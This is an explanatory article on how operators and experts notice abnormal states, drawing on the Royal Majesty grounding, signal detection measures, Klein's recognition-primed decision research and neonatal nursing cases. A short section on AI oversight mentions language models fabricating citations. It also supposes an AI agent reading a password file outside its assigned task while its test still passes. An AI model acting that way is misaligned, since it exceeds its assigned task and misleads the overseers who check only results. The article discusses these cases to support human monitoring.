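# How Experts Recognise Abnormal States in Automated Systems, and Whether Training Improves It

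## What does an operator have to do to notice an abnormal state?

Many systems that once needed constant handling now run by themselves, with an operator responsible for watching them and stepping in when needed. Ship's officers, nuclear plant crews, radiologists who read scans with the help of software, and people who review the output of AI systems all do this work. Part of the job is to notice an abnormal state, which is a condition or output of the system that departs from proper working in a way that matters. Experienced operators often notice one before they can say what is wrong. Researchers in psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have tried to explain how they do this, when their sense of trouble can be trusted, and whether practice improves it.

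### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a pre-programmed track, using position data from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable separated enough to cut off the satellite signal. The receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from speed and compass heading without accounting for wind and current. The autopilot's software did not read the flag that marked these data as invalid, and kept steering by them. Wind and sea carried the ship slowly west-southwest. At 22:25 the next night it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

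*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the voyage. When the ship's GPS receiver lost the satellites, it chirped for one second. From then on, its small screen in the chart room behind the main console showed the letters SOL (no valid satellite position) and DR (dead reckoning). The officers testified that they knew what the letters meant. None of them noticed, although they took coordinates from that receiver every hour.

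On the second evening, the chief officer picked up a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the target, but he assumed it was that buoy. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had seen it. Lookouts reported a yellow light to the second officer, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them. According to the NTSB, the error went undetected for more than 34 hours, nearly the whole voyage.

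### From fault to action

The phrase "the crew missed it" covers several steps that can fail separately. A fault occurs (here, in the cable) and produces symptoms. The position data stop correcting for drift, and the ship leaves its track. Sensors or displays have to carry those symptoms to where a person can perceive them. The crew then has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act.

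On the Royal Majesty, almost every sign failed at a different step. The depth sounder could have warned of shallow water, the plainest symptom, but its alarm was set to 0 metres, the setting for harbours, instead of the usual 3. The NTSB judged that the usual setting might have given the second officer as much as 40 minutes' warning. The GPS screen displayed the letters, but the crew did not notice them. The chief officer noticed the radar target but misread it. The lookouts noticed the lights and the white water and reported them, but the man with the authority to act did not do so.

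*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinctions for AI systems. A cue is a piece of information that an observer treats as a sign of the system's condition. In this framework, monitoring can succeed only if the relevant cues are available to the overseer, who must then detect them and interpret them correctly. Intervening then requires authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible at that moment. The framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar and draws on earlier literature. Gaube, Langer and colleagues applied it to four settings, including air traffic control and medical diagnosis, by filling in a template for each. This makes it useful for identifying where failures might occur, but it doesn't show how often each one does.

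Noticing needs separate treatment partly because research so often skips it. In most laboratory studies of problem solving, the experimenter gives participants a problem, so they never have to discover that one exists. Even experiments on detection usually mark out each trial and ask for an answer at the end. Nobody asked the second officer at 20:30 whether things looked normal. He was running a watch, with a map display that showed the ship on its track and a lookout who had seen a light.

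Operators also have to recognise real symptoms while many other readings are changing. Mumaw and colleagues, in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), studied how operators at two plants kept watch during normal running. The control rooms differed, but in both the difficulty was finding the indications worth pursuing among the many that were changing anyway, rather than spotting one faint sign among steady readings. A working plant usually has some equipment out of order. Much of this is harmless, and some of it can't be repaired until the next shutdown. A reading can therefore be unusual without indicating an abnormal state, and an operator who investigated every oddity would have little time for anything else. The operators coped by making important readings more conspicuous, cutting down meaningless changes and creating new information for themselves.

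A person can also notice an abnormal state without diagnosing it. When the Royal Majesty heeled over shortly before it ran aground, the master felt it at his desk and ran to the bridge without knowing the cause. In subtler cases the two steps are harder to separate, because a person may recognise a sign only if they already have a possible explanation in mind.

### Alarms, checks and recognition

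Operators detect abnormal states in roughly three ways, and the ship had all of them available.

Detection by rule or alarm requires someone to decide in advance which quantity to measure and what limit it must not cross. An alarm does not tire, and it catches every crossing of its limit, including harmless ones, but it misses whatever its designer did not foresee. The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the receiver's position and the autopilot's dead-reckoning estimate differed by more than 200 metres. After the cable failed, both figures came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm could not go off, even though nothing in it was broken.

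Systematic checking means comparing the system with another source at set intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong. It can catch faults that nobody foresaw, provided the other source is independent. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, on the master's instructions, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so they were comparing the GPS with itself. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which fixes position from land-based radio stations, and it showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with how far off its track the ship must have been by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks. Checking also misses whatever happens between checks or is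 not on the list. It takes time, and people are inclined to stop doing it after years without a discrepancy.

Detection by recognition happens when an operator sees that a situation does not fit a pattern they know, and it needs no rule written beforehand. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not generally visible from them, so an officer who knew those waters could have found them odd without calculating anything. The psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model uses the same quick matching to explain how experts choose an action without comparing options. Recognition depends on having learned what normal looks like, and it fails when a fault happens to look normal, as it did when the wrong buoy turned up at the right time and place. A feeling that something is wrong can also be mistaken, and it comes with no record that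 a colleague could inspect.

### Faulty AI outputs and misbehaving agents

With AI systems, the operator may have to notice an abnormal output or an abnormal state of the system itself. When a language model fabricates a citation to an article or a court judgment, the output is abnormal, but no component has failed and the system may be running exactly as it does when it produces correct references. The fabricated reference has an author, a title and a year in the proper format. Software that looks up each title in a catalogue will flag the missing ones, but it will pass a real article that does not support the claim. A reviewer who opens every source will catch both problems but will take longer. A specialist may suspect the reference on reading it, because they know that the author has never worked on that subject.

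An abnormal state is harder to define for an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a series of actions with tools such as a command line or an email account. Suppose someone tells an agent to repair one failing test in a piece of software, and it starts reading a file of passwords. The access rules may allow this, in which case the step is abnormal only because it falls outside the assigned task. The test may also pass at the end, and then a person who checks only the result will find nothing wrong.

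Gaube and colleagues list several cues for AI systems, including broken rules of the field, disagreement with a valid outside benchmark, and a shift in the overall distribution of outputs from what people expect. Some of these cues appear only across many outputs. A reviewer who reads outputs one at a time cannot notice a shift in their distribution, however expert they are.

### Hits, false alarms and rare faults

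Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory began in the study of perception, and it supplies the measures needed to test whether someone has become better at noticing. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe an observer who judges each case by some quantity, which for an operator might be how suspicious the case seems, and flags the case when that quantity exceeds a criterion. Abnormal cases seem more suspicious on average than normal ones, but the two sets overlap. The hit rate, H, is the share of abnormal cases that the observer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of normal cases that the observer flags. Lowering the criterion raises both rates. H can rise while F falls only if the overlap shrinks.

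Two formulas separate these effects:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d', is sensitivity, which is the distance in standard deviations between the average normal case and the average abnormal case. A d' of 0 means the observer cannot tell normal cases from abnormal ones. The second measure, c, gives the position of the criterion, and it is positive for an observer who is reluctant to flag and negative for one who flags freely. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, H is 0.9332 and F is 0.3085, which gives z values of 1.5 and −0.5, a d' of 2.00 and a c of −0.50.

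For example, a reviewer might read 1,000 AI outputs, of which 10 are abnormal. The share of abnormal cases, called the prevalence, is then 1%. If the reviewer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, d' is about 2.49. The reviewer catches 8 of the 10 abnormal outputs but also flags about 50 of the 990 normal ones, so only about 14% of the flags are correct. The table compares this reviewer with three others who read the same 1,000 outputs.

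| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Expected hits | Expected false alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Stricter criterion | 56% | 1% | 2.49 | 1.08 | 5.6 | 10 | 36% |
| Looser criterion | 90% | 11.4% | 2.49 | −0.04 | 9 | 113 | 7% |
| Higher sensitivity | 80% | 1% | 3.17 | 0.74 | 8 | 10 | 45% |

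The stricter reviewer looks much more reliable to anyone who has to follow up the flags, but misses more than four in ten abnormal outputs. The looser one catches nine in ten but also raises 113 false alarms. Both tell good outputs from bad as well as the first reviewer does. Which of them to prefer depends on how much harm a miss does and how much a false alarm does, which the formulas don't measure.

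Low prevalence causes most of the trouble. If 100 of the 1,000 outputs were abnormal, the first reviewer's rates would give 80 hits and 45 false alarms, so about 64% of the flags would be right. This comparison is slightly too simple because it holds the rates fixed, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

Mistaking a change in criterion for a change in sensitivity can lead to the wrong remedy. Factory quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias rather than failing attention, so remedies aimed at sensitivity would fail. Radiologists in the 1940s worried that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, and differing criteria turned out to be part of the reason. The profession responded by having them read every image with a liberal criterion first and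 then re-read the positives with a conservative one.

The measure d' is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for normal and abnormal cases. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect, and testing it requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no answers. Small samples are probably a bigger problem. Eight hits out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97% for the true hit rate, so a study with ten abnormal cases provides little evidence about whether anybody improved.

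Accident investigations cannot fill the gap, because they start from a case that someone missed. The NTSB could establish which reports the second officer did not act on on 10 June, but it had no count of the other nights when lookouts reported strange lights and nothing was wrong. Without that count, we can't tell whether he could not see what the lights meant or simply wanted far more evidence before he would doubt the map. Similarly, if graduates of a training course catch nine abnormal cases in ten where they used to catch eight, they may have become better at recognising abnormal cases, or they may only be flagging more cases overall. Finding out which requires measuring how often they flag normal cases as well as abnormal ones.

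## How do experienced people size up a situation without comparing options?

The recognition-primed decision (RPD) model came out of a study of fireground commanders, the officers who decide where crews and equipment go at a fire. Gary Klein and two colleagues at his small research firm in Ohio began interviewing them in 1985. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reported that the commanders usually considered only one option, so the researchers' hypothesis had been too conservative. They had guessed that commanders would cut the list to two options and compare those, which they thought was a radical idea. They reasoned that a fire leaves no time for the method in textbook decision theory, in which a person lists the options, scores each one on several criteria and picks the best total.

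### The fireground study

The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years of firefighting experience and at least 12 each. Each interview took about two hours and usually covered one difficult or unusual incident. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline from it and went through the events again, asking what the officer had seen and known at each point and what else he could have done. The 32 incidents they collected were 29 fires, two rescues and one gas leak.

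The researchers counted a moment as a decision point if the commander could have taken more than one course of action. Commanders seldom thought of these moments as decisions. When an officer could name no alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes they suggested an alternative themselves. Klein and colleagues call this part of the analysis largely inferential. This affects how to read the result, because counting more moments when only one action was sensible raises the share of "decisions" that people seem to make without comparing options.

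The incidents included 156 decision points, about five each. The commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do at 127 of them (81%), deliberately compared options at 18 (just under 12%), and had to invent a course of action at the other 11. (The discussion in the same report gives the number of comparisons as 16.) Even the comparisons were brief. One commander, who had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned, chose a hand ladder instead of the remains of the staircase because it was safer.

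By the commanders' own estimates, about 78% of the decisions took less than a minute. That includes only the time spent choosing an action, not the time spent sizing up the fire, which the researchers came to think was often more important.

Recognition was less common at one fire, where an oil tank at a pumping station ruptured in midwinter and burned for a week, with flames more than 50 feet high. It accounted for 10 of the 22 decision points there, compared with 117 of 134 elsewhere. None of the local chiefs had seen anything like it. "Our heads were like stone," the commander said afterwards. They argued about what to do for two days and spent a third day planning. They got the fire out largely because they brought in consultants who had fought such fires and saw at once what was needed. The lower rate of recognition fits the idea that recognition depends on experience. However, the chiefs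 also had more time and decided in groups, and either of these could have led them to compare options.

### The steps of the model

In a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993), edited by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, Klein describes what a commander gains by recognising a situation as typical. The commander can tell which cues deserve attention, which can be ignored, and which goals look achievable. The commander also has expectancies, which are predictions of what will happen next if this reading of the situation is right. A typical action comes to mind first, with others to consider after it.

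If there is time, the commander tests that action by mental simulation. He imagines carrying it out in this building with this crew and looks for where it might go wrong. If he finds no problem, he gives the order. If he finds a problem, he changes the plan to fix it or, if he can't, drops the action and considers the next in the queue. He never compares one action with another. He looks for the first one that will work, not the best one, an approach that the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

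Klein described the model in three forms. In the simplest, the commander recognises the situation and acts. In the second, he mentally simulates the action before taking it. The third adds diagnosis. If the situation is unfamiliar or events don't match his expectations, the commander looks for more information and reassesses before going on. Later accounts often treat diagnosis as a separate variant.

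A fire in a four-storey apartment building shows how these fit together. The commander saw no smoke at the front. In the basement he found a laundry chute alight, which he took to be a vertical-shaft fire that had only just started. The cue to watch was how far the fire had climbed. His goal was to put it out before it spread. The standard method is to attack from above, so he sent crews with hoses to the upper floors, expecting them to get there ahead of the fire. Up to this point he was using the simple match.

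The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. The commander walked back to the front of the building and saw smoke coming from under the eaves. He pictured how the fire must have climbed to the top floor and pushed smoke along the corridor there. This new reading changed his goal to getting people out and made the front staircase, which had not mattered before, the main escape route. He now expected that the fire might spread too fast for a complete evacuation, so he called for more crews and started a search. Everyone got out, though the fire gutted the building. He had not weighed fighting the fire against evacuating, because evacuation was obvious to him once he saw the situation differently.

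Klein and colleagues describe a rescue that shows mental simulation more clearly. A semi-conscious woman hung face down from the metal supports of a highway sign, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger her and the crew, while attaching it from behind would strain her back. He then considered a strap, which had the same fault, and could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters wear on ladders, which buckles easily from behind, and called for it less than a minute after he arrived.

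### What experience leaves in memory

This works only if commanders have retained something from years of fires that they can match a new fire against. The researchers had expected commanders to reason from particular fires they remembered, but found only three examples when they asked about this specifically. In one, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.

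Klein and colleagues suggest that memories of hundreds of similar fires blend into a prototype. A prototype of a house fire, for example, is a general picture that includes the usual layouts and the usual ways of fighting the fire. The order in which the rescue commander thought of harness and strap suggests that a prototype also includes a ranked set of responses. The prototype explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on the commanders' failure to name particular fires, and people can be influenced by a particular memory without being aware of recalling it.

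Some of what the fire officers had learned was perceptual. An experienced officer can feel underfoot that a roof has gone spongy because there is fire beneath it, while to a beginner any roof can feel spongy. The officers could not describe the difference, and people learn it only by walking on roofs with and without fire beneath them.

Chess gave psychologists a way to measure such knowledge without relying on experts' descriptions of it. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon, whose findings Klein compares with his own, showed players a chess position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master rebuilt far more of a position from a real game than weaker players did. This advantage largely disappeared when the pieces were placed at random, so it could not have come from a better general memory. Chase and Simon proposed that players store familiar groups of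 pieces, which rarely appear on a random board, as single units called chunks, and that a master has stored a great many of them.

A commander who sees smoke at the eaves and thinks of a fire spreading along the top floor may be doing something similar. The comparison is limited because a chess player can see every piece, while much of a fire is hidden behind walls. Rebuilding a position from memory is also a different task from choosing a good move in it.

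### Checking the interviews

All the fireground evidence came from people describing their own thinking, sometimes years after the event. Psychologists had shown in the 1970s that people can be wrong about why they did something. Klein and colleagues knew this work and tried to reduce such errors. They asked officers what they had seen, heard and thought at a given moment, rather than simply why they had acted. They also probed first for signs that officers had calculated or compared options, and accepted another description only when they found none. They presented the results as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of the model.

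The commanders might still have compared options without being aware of it. Klein replies that nobody can prove the absence of a hidden process, so those who believe in one must provide the evidence. That is fair, but interviews can't show whether commanders compared options unconsciously. The safer claim is that they rarely did so consciously.

The coding is also open to objection. The people who proposed the model sorted the decision points themselves, and in the first study they did not formally check whether two coders would sort them alike, but criticised and reread one another's analyses instead. Later work in the same research programme found 87% to 94% agreement between coders. This suggests that the coders understood the categories in the same way, but the categories may still not match how the commanders made their decisions.

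The share of decisions made by recognition also fell in the later studies, as these figures from Klein's chapter show.

| People studied | Decision points | Handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Urban fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
| Experienced urban fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Less experienced urban fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
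| Tank platoon leaders in their first days of training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The first study counted every decision point in an incident, including trivial ones. When the researchers counted only difficult command decisions, the share that experienced commanders made by recognition dropped to 58%. The well-known 80% therefore overstates how often people rely on recognition when a decision is hard. However, the coding rule lowered the recognition figures, because it counted any sign that someone had contrasted two options, even briefly, as comparison. Klein argues that people with less experience compare options more. The second study found a gap of 12 percentage points in that direction, but with so few decisions it could easily be chance. The engineers were not under time pressure, so haste can't explain why they relied on recognition.

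Video avoids some of the problems of memory. For *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) fitted 23 UK incident commanders with head-mounted cameras and recorded 33 incidents. Two of the researchers, both experienced fire officers, labelled when the commanders were assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. Within a day, each commander watched the recording and explained their thinking at the time, which the researchers used to check the labels. The two officers labelled three excerpts independently and agreed on more than 95% of the sequence.

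Official guidance for UK fire services assumed that commanders assess, then plan, then act. At 27 of the 33 incidents, the first step after assessment was action. Counting only each commander's first recorded incident, 78% of the steps after assessment were action and the rest were planning. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues tested such figures against an even split, which is a lenient comparison because their commanders acted about 17 times per incident and planned five or six times. Even if the order had been random, roughly three-quarters of the steps after assessment would have been action. The recordings are better evidence that commanders rarely stopped to plan than that assessment triggers action directly.

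The videos also showed little sign that commanders anticipated the consequences of their actions. This fits poorly with the RPD model, in which mental simulation is the main safeguard against a bad first idea. Most of the decisions may have been simple matches that needed no simulation, or the commanders may have simulated too quickly and quietly for a camera to record. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues also suggest that a cue may trigger an action through simple association, as in a habit. A habit requires neither expectancies nor a picture of the situation, and video alone can't show whether a commander acted from habit or went through the fuller process that Klein describes.

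The setting of a study also seems to affect how much deliberation researchers observe. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues cite a Scandinavian study by Rake and Njå, who observed 22 commanders and interviewed them about real incidents, and found that they acted mostly by reflex and procedure. When the same researchers gave 28 commanders hypothetical scenarios, they found more deliberation. People considering a hypothetical fire have time to weigh options, so exercises on paper may exaggerate how much people deliberate at work.

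### Is the first option a good one?

None of these studies measured how good the decisions were. Klein and colleagues say they studied how commanders decided, not whether they were right, and they found errors of judgement in some incidents. The officers counted as experts because of their rank and years of service. In a companion report, *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) warn that rank and experience don't always track performance. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, want a stricter definition of experts as people who reliably perform better, and they warn against judging expertise by a style of reasoning. A finding that experts chosen by seniority decide quickly therefore describes senior people, who are not necessarily the people who perform better.

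The end of the highway rescue illustrates the same point. The ladder belt was made to fit a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat, and the slender woman slipped through it. Luckily, she fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have secured her by tying a rope to her wrists. Firefighters no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool, and the idea had not occurred to him. Mental simulation can reveal faults in the options a person thinks of, but it can't supply options they haven't thought of, and here it also failed to reveal that the belt was too big.

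Simulation can also lead someone to misjudge a situation. Klein discusses an Israeli general who had to judge what a Libyan airliner was doing over Israeli-held territory in 1973. The aircraft had seemed about to land, then had turned away to the west. The general tried to imagine why a legitimate pilot would do this. He couldn't, so he concluded that the flight was not legitimate and had it forced down. It was a passenger flight that had lost its way, and more than 100 people died. Klein writes that even in retrospect it is hard to specify a better decision strategy, but that seems too generous. The general knew little about what the crew could see or believed, so his failure to think of an innocent explanation was weak evidence that there was none.

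Chess allows a better test of quality because strong players and computer programs can score each move. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, showed positions to 34 players and asked each for an immediate choice, then for other candidate moves, and finally for the best of them. Players named about three moves on average, and the first was generally better than the second, which was better than the third. Time pressure did not lower the quality of the strongest players' moves. These results are close to Klein's claim that experienced people tend to think of a workable option first.

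The claim holds less well among less skilled players. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 92 players who were good but mostly well short of grandmaster. The first move they thought of was not clearly better than later ones, but their intuitive choices were no worse than their considered ones. They did worst under time pressure in tactical positions, where the player has to find a concrete move at once rather than a long-term plan. The study used only four positions, so it gives little evidence about where intuition begins to fail.

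In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) found that both experts and weaker players chose better moves in tactical chess problems after deliberating than the ones they had first favoured. eSchool News, in *Is the power of intuition overrated?* (2012), took the result to mean that people are better off thinking. That may well be true when a problem has a calculable answer and there is time to work it out, but a fire gets worse while the commander thinks.

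The finding is consistent with the RPD model, because an action can be good enough to use and still be open to improvement. Klein himself accepts that recognition is unsuitable for some tasks. An officer working out the worst thing an enemy could do needs to consider a wide range of possibilities, and relying on recognition can produce tunnel vision.

### Choosing an action and noticing a fault

The RPD model explains how someone who already faces a problem can quickly reach a reasonable action. A fire commander is called to a fire that somebody else has noticed, but an operator watching an automated system has to notice the problem themselves unless an alarm sounds.

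The officers of the Royal Majesty recognised their situation as a normal approach to the Boston traffic lanes, but they were wrong. The model fits their case rather well, because they had cues to look for, a buoy they expected to see, a goal, and a typical action, which was to carry on. Matching a situation to the wrong pattern can feel the same as matching it to the right one.

In the model, people discover that they have misread a situation when events violate their expectancies. The model does not specify how large the discrepancy must be, which of many changing readings a person will check against their expectancies, or when they will explain a discrepancy away. The fireground interviews provide little evidence on these points, because a mismatch led a commander to change his view at only three of the 156 decision points, once just before a floor collapsed. The interviews also covered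 only real emergencies, so, like accident investigations, they leave the false-alarm rate unknown.

Radiology research comes closer to measuring this kind of recognition. In 2016 Karla Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for half a second each and asked how abnormal each one seemed. The radiologists distinguished cancer cases from normal ones better than chance. Because the set included normal images, a tendency to rate images as abnormal could not explain this result. The radiologists still did better than chance to some extent when they saw only the opposite breast, which contained no tumour. These findings suggest that experts can pick up a general impression of abnormality without finding its source.

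That impression was far too unreliable to use as a diagnosis. The radiologists also knew that some images were abnormal and, as in most detection experiments, had to give an answer for each image.

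## How does knowing what is normal let someone notice what is wrong?

Evans's radiologists were asked whether what they saw looked abnormal. An operator watching a system that seems to be running well gets no such prompt, so something else has to make them start to doubt. Researchers have offered two main accounts of how that doubt begins, which differ on how much the person must already know.

### Two accounts of noticing

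In one account, published by the management scholar David Cowan in 1986, small gaps build up between what a person observes and what they want to see. The person does nothing about these gaps until they add up to more than some threshold. The person then notices them and decides whether the situation is a problem. A shop owner might ignore the first four late deliveries and start to worry at the fifth. Cowan did not base the model on data or analysis of real cases.

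In 2005 Gary Klein, Rebecca Pliske, Beth Crandall and David Woods argued that this account does not explain the hardest step, which is how people notice the discrepancies they add up. A reading is out of place only compared with what someone expected, and what they expected depends on their frame, meaning their current understanding of the situation. To catch a subtle problem, a person has to start doubting the frame, and some of the evidence against it becomes visible only once they do.

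Klein's team also compared observations with what a person expects, while Cowan compared them with what the person wants. A fire commander doesn't want a building to burn, but if the fire behaves as he expects, he has nothing new to notice. A reading can also be suspiciously good. The NRC, the US nuclear power regulator, reviewed research on how control-room crews think and included a version of this idea developed for space shuttle missions. In that version, any unexpected event needs explaining, whether it helps or harms the mission.

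On the Royal Majesty, the chief officer both wanted and expected to see the radar target, so he had no reason to worry under either account.

### A cold baby or a sick one

One of the team's cases comes from Crandall's earlier research on nurses in neonatal intensive care. An experienced nurse was supervising a trainee who had nearly finished her orientation. Towards the end of a shift, the nurse walked past an incubator and the baby caught her eye. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. She looked at his chart, which showed an unstable temperature. His heel was still bleeding several minutes after being pricked for a blood test. She asked the trainee how he was doing, and the trainee said he seemed kind of sleepy. The nurse went straight to the doctor, who started antibiotics and ordered cultures. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening response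 to infection.

The trainee had been looking after the same baby with the same chart. His temperature had dropped at each of four readings. She had noticed it dropping, thought he was getting cold, and turned up the heat in the incubator. Her instructor considered the temperatures together with his skin, bleeding and sleepiness, and concluded that he was getting sick. A baby who is merely cold should warm up in a warmer incubator, so the trainee could have checked her explanation against the readings, but she did not see the pattern in them.

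A defender of Cowan could say that the instructor simply had more symptoms to add up. Klein's team answer that she was worried at first glance, before she saw the chart, and that this worry led her to look for the other signs. That is a good answer if she remembered the order correctly, but she told the story knowing the diagnosis, and hindsight could easily have made her first glance seem more decisive than it was.

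It is also unclear what the trainee lacked. Klein's team write in one place that she could probably tell normal skin from mottled skin, but had no alternative explanation of the baby's condition that the mottling would fit. Elsewhere they write that she could not judge changes in skin and had to rely on more obvious signs such as temperature. The instructor did not know whether the trainee had missed the signs or had seen them and failed to connect them. The difference matters for training because someone who can't see mottling needs to look at many babies with and without it, while someone who sees it but doesn't connect it with other signs needs to learn how the signs of sepsis fit together.

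### Keeping or changing a frame

This reading of the case is based on the data/frame model, which Klein had developed with other colleagues. In the model, people use a few observations to form a frame, such as a story about what has happened or a script for how such events usually go. The frame then guides their search for more data and determines what they count as data.

People can elaborate a frame by adding details that fit, as the instructor did when she read the falling temperatures as part of an infection. They can question it, which Klein's team consider the critical step in detecting a problem. They can also preserve it by explaining away whatever doesn't fit, compare it with a rival frame, or replace it.

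People can easily replace a mistaken frame when the evidence plainly contradicts it. In a naval exercise, the commander of a cruiser expected a raid by about 40 aircraft. When six appeared about 250 miles away, he assumed they were the leading group, since large raids often fly in smaller flights. His side sent four aircraft to intercept them and counted all six as shot down. Then more than 30 aircraft came in from another direction, and he could see that the first six had been a feint. The second raid clearly didn't fit his frame, and noticing it on radar took no special expertise, but by then it was too late to intercept it at a safe range.

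Another neonatal nurse saw symptoms that conflicted with a test result. A large newborn was pale, sweating and shaking, but a test strip put her blood sugar between 45 and 90, and only a result below 45 counted as critical. The nurse knew that big babies are prone to low blood sugar, and this one looked to her as if she had it. She repeated the test several times, and wondered whether the strips were faulty or she had rinsed the blood off with hot water instead of cold. When someone from the laboratory happened to visit the unit, the nurse asked for a proper measurement, which gave a result of 25.

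This nurse repeatedly explained away an objective measurement to keep an account she already believed, and the trainee did much the same with the falling temperatures. One was right and the other wrong, and the data/frame model has no rule for telling the two apart in advance. The nurse did have a specific reason to distrust the strip, and she found an independent way to check it. Without such a check, a person who keeps explaining away evidence may stay fixed on a wrong explanation.

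The two accounts make different predictions about a run of small anomalies. If Cowan is right, each anomaly adds a little doubt, so doubt should grow fairly steadily. Klein's team expect that a person who has explained away the first few will become more committed to the frame, until it suddenly gives way. They suggest an experiment to test this but did not run it. Some people would see a conclusive piece of contrary evidence on its own, and others would see it after several minor anomalies that are easy to explain away. Klein's team predict that the evidence will have less effect on the second group, whereas it should have more if doubts simply add up.

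They also write that none of the cases they studied fits the idea that people recognise a problem once enough discrepancies have accumulated. That seems too strong. In one case, a nurse saw fine tremors on one side of a very premature baby and suspected seizures, but the doctors disagreed. The next night the tremors seemed stronger and more frequent, and the baby's oxygen level dropped with each one. By the third night she had convinced a physician that these might be seizures, and tests found a severe bleed. The nurse's suspicion on the first night fits the idea that expertise lets someone see subtle cues. The physician's change of mind looks more like Cowan's model, because the evidence accumulated until it was enough to persuade the physician.

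The newer account also has to explain what makes people start to doubt the frame, if they see certain cues only after they doubt it. Klein's team trace this problem to the Danish philosopher Harald Høffding, who asked in 1889 how anyone can recognise a thing before knowing what it is. They suggest that in subtle cases, noticing the cue and changing the frame may be the same act. On this view, the instructor saw a baby who might be in trouble as soon as she saw the skin as mottled, without a separate step of working out what it meant. This may well describe her experience, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a researcher would need some sign that a person had begun to doubt the frame other than their noticing the problem.

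### Missing events and trends

A person who knows what should happen next can notice when it doesn't. During the 1991 war over Kuwait, the commander of a US cruiser received a report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet, an anti-ship missile, in his general direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship. Then he noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about the missile. If it were real, they should all have been detecting it and alerting one another. He decided that the report was probably wrong, which it was, and turned his main attention to other things while keeping the ship in a defensive posture.

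The strength of a cue like this depends on how reliably the missing event would have occurred. Suppose the other ships would report a real missile 19 times in 20 and never report one that wasn't there. Their silence would then be 20 times as likely without a missile as with one. If they reported only half of real missiles, their silence would be only twice as likely. The commander therefore needed to know how the other crews and their equipment would behave. The Royal Majesty's officers could learn nothing from the silence of their position alarm, because it could no longer go off.

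Many of the cues Klein's team found were changes in a reading or in its rate of change. One low temperature might mean little, but four falling readings suggest where a baby's condition is heading. Studies of anaesthesia describe a similar pattern, known as "going sour", in which a patient slowly gets worse but no single symptom looks serious enough to signal a problem. The decline eventually becomes obvious, but by then there may be no time to correct it. A display that updates slowly can hide the early part of such a trend.

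Some experts set a deadline for what they expect to happen. One wildland firefighter said that when things were going more slowly than expected, he set an egg timer in his mind, and he withdrew if conditions kept getting worse. A surgeon removing a gallbladder through small incisions would allow another five minutes to identify the right duct before changing to open surgery. Without a deadline, people can easily keep waiting, because there is no set point at which they would conclude that the expected event has failed to happen.

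These two were also watching for a shrinking margin of safety, which can be a problem before anything has gone wrong. Stronger wind puts a fire crew at greater risk even if no flames are near them. Cowan's model could include this if the crew wanted a wide margin, but they would still have to know how wind affects that margin.

### Looking for trouble

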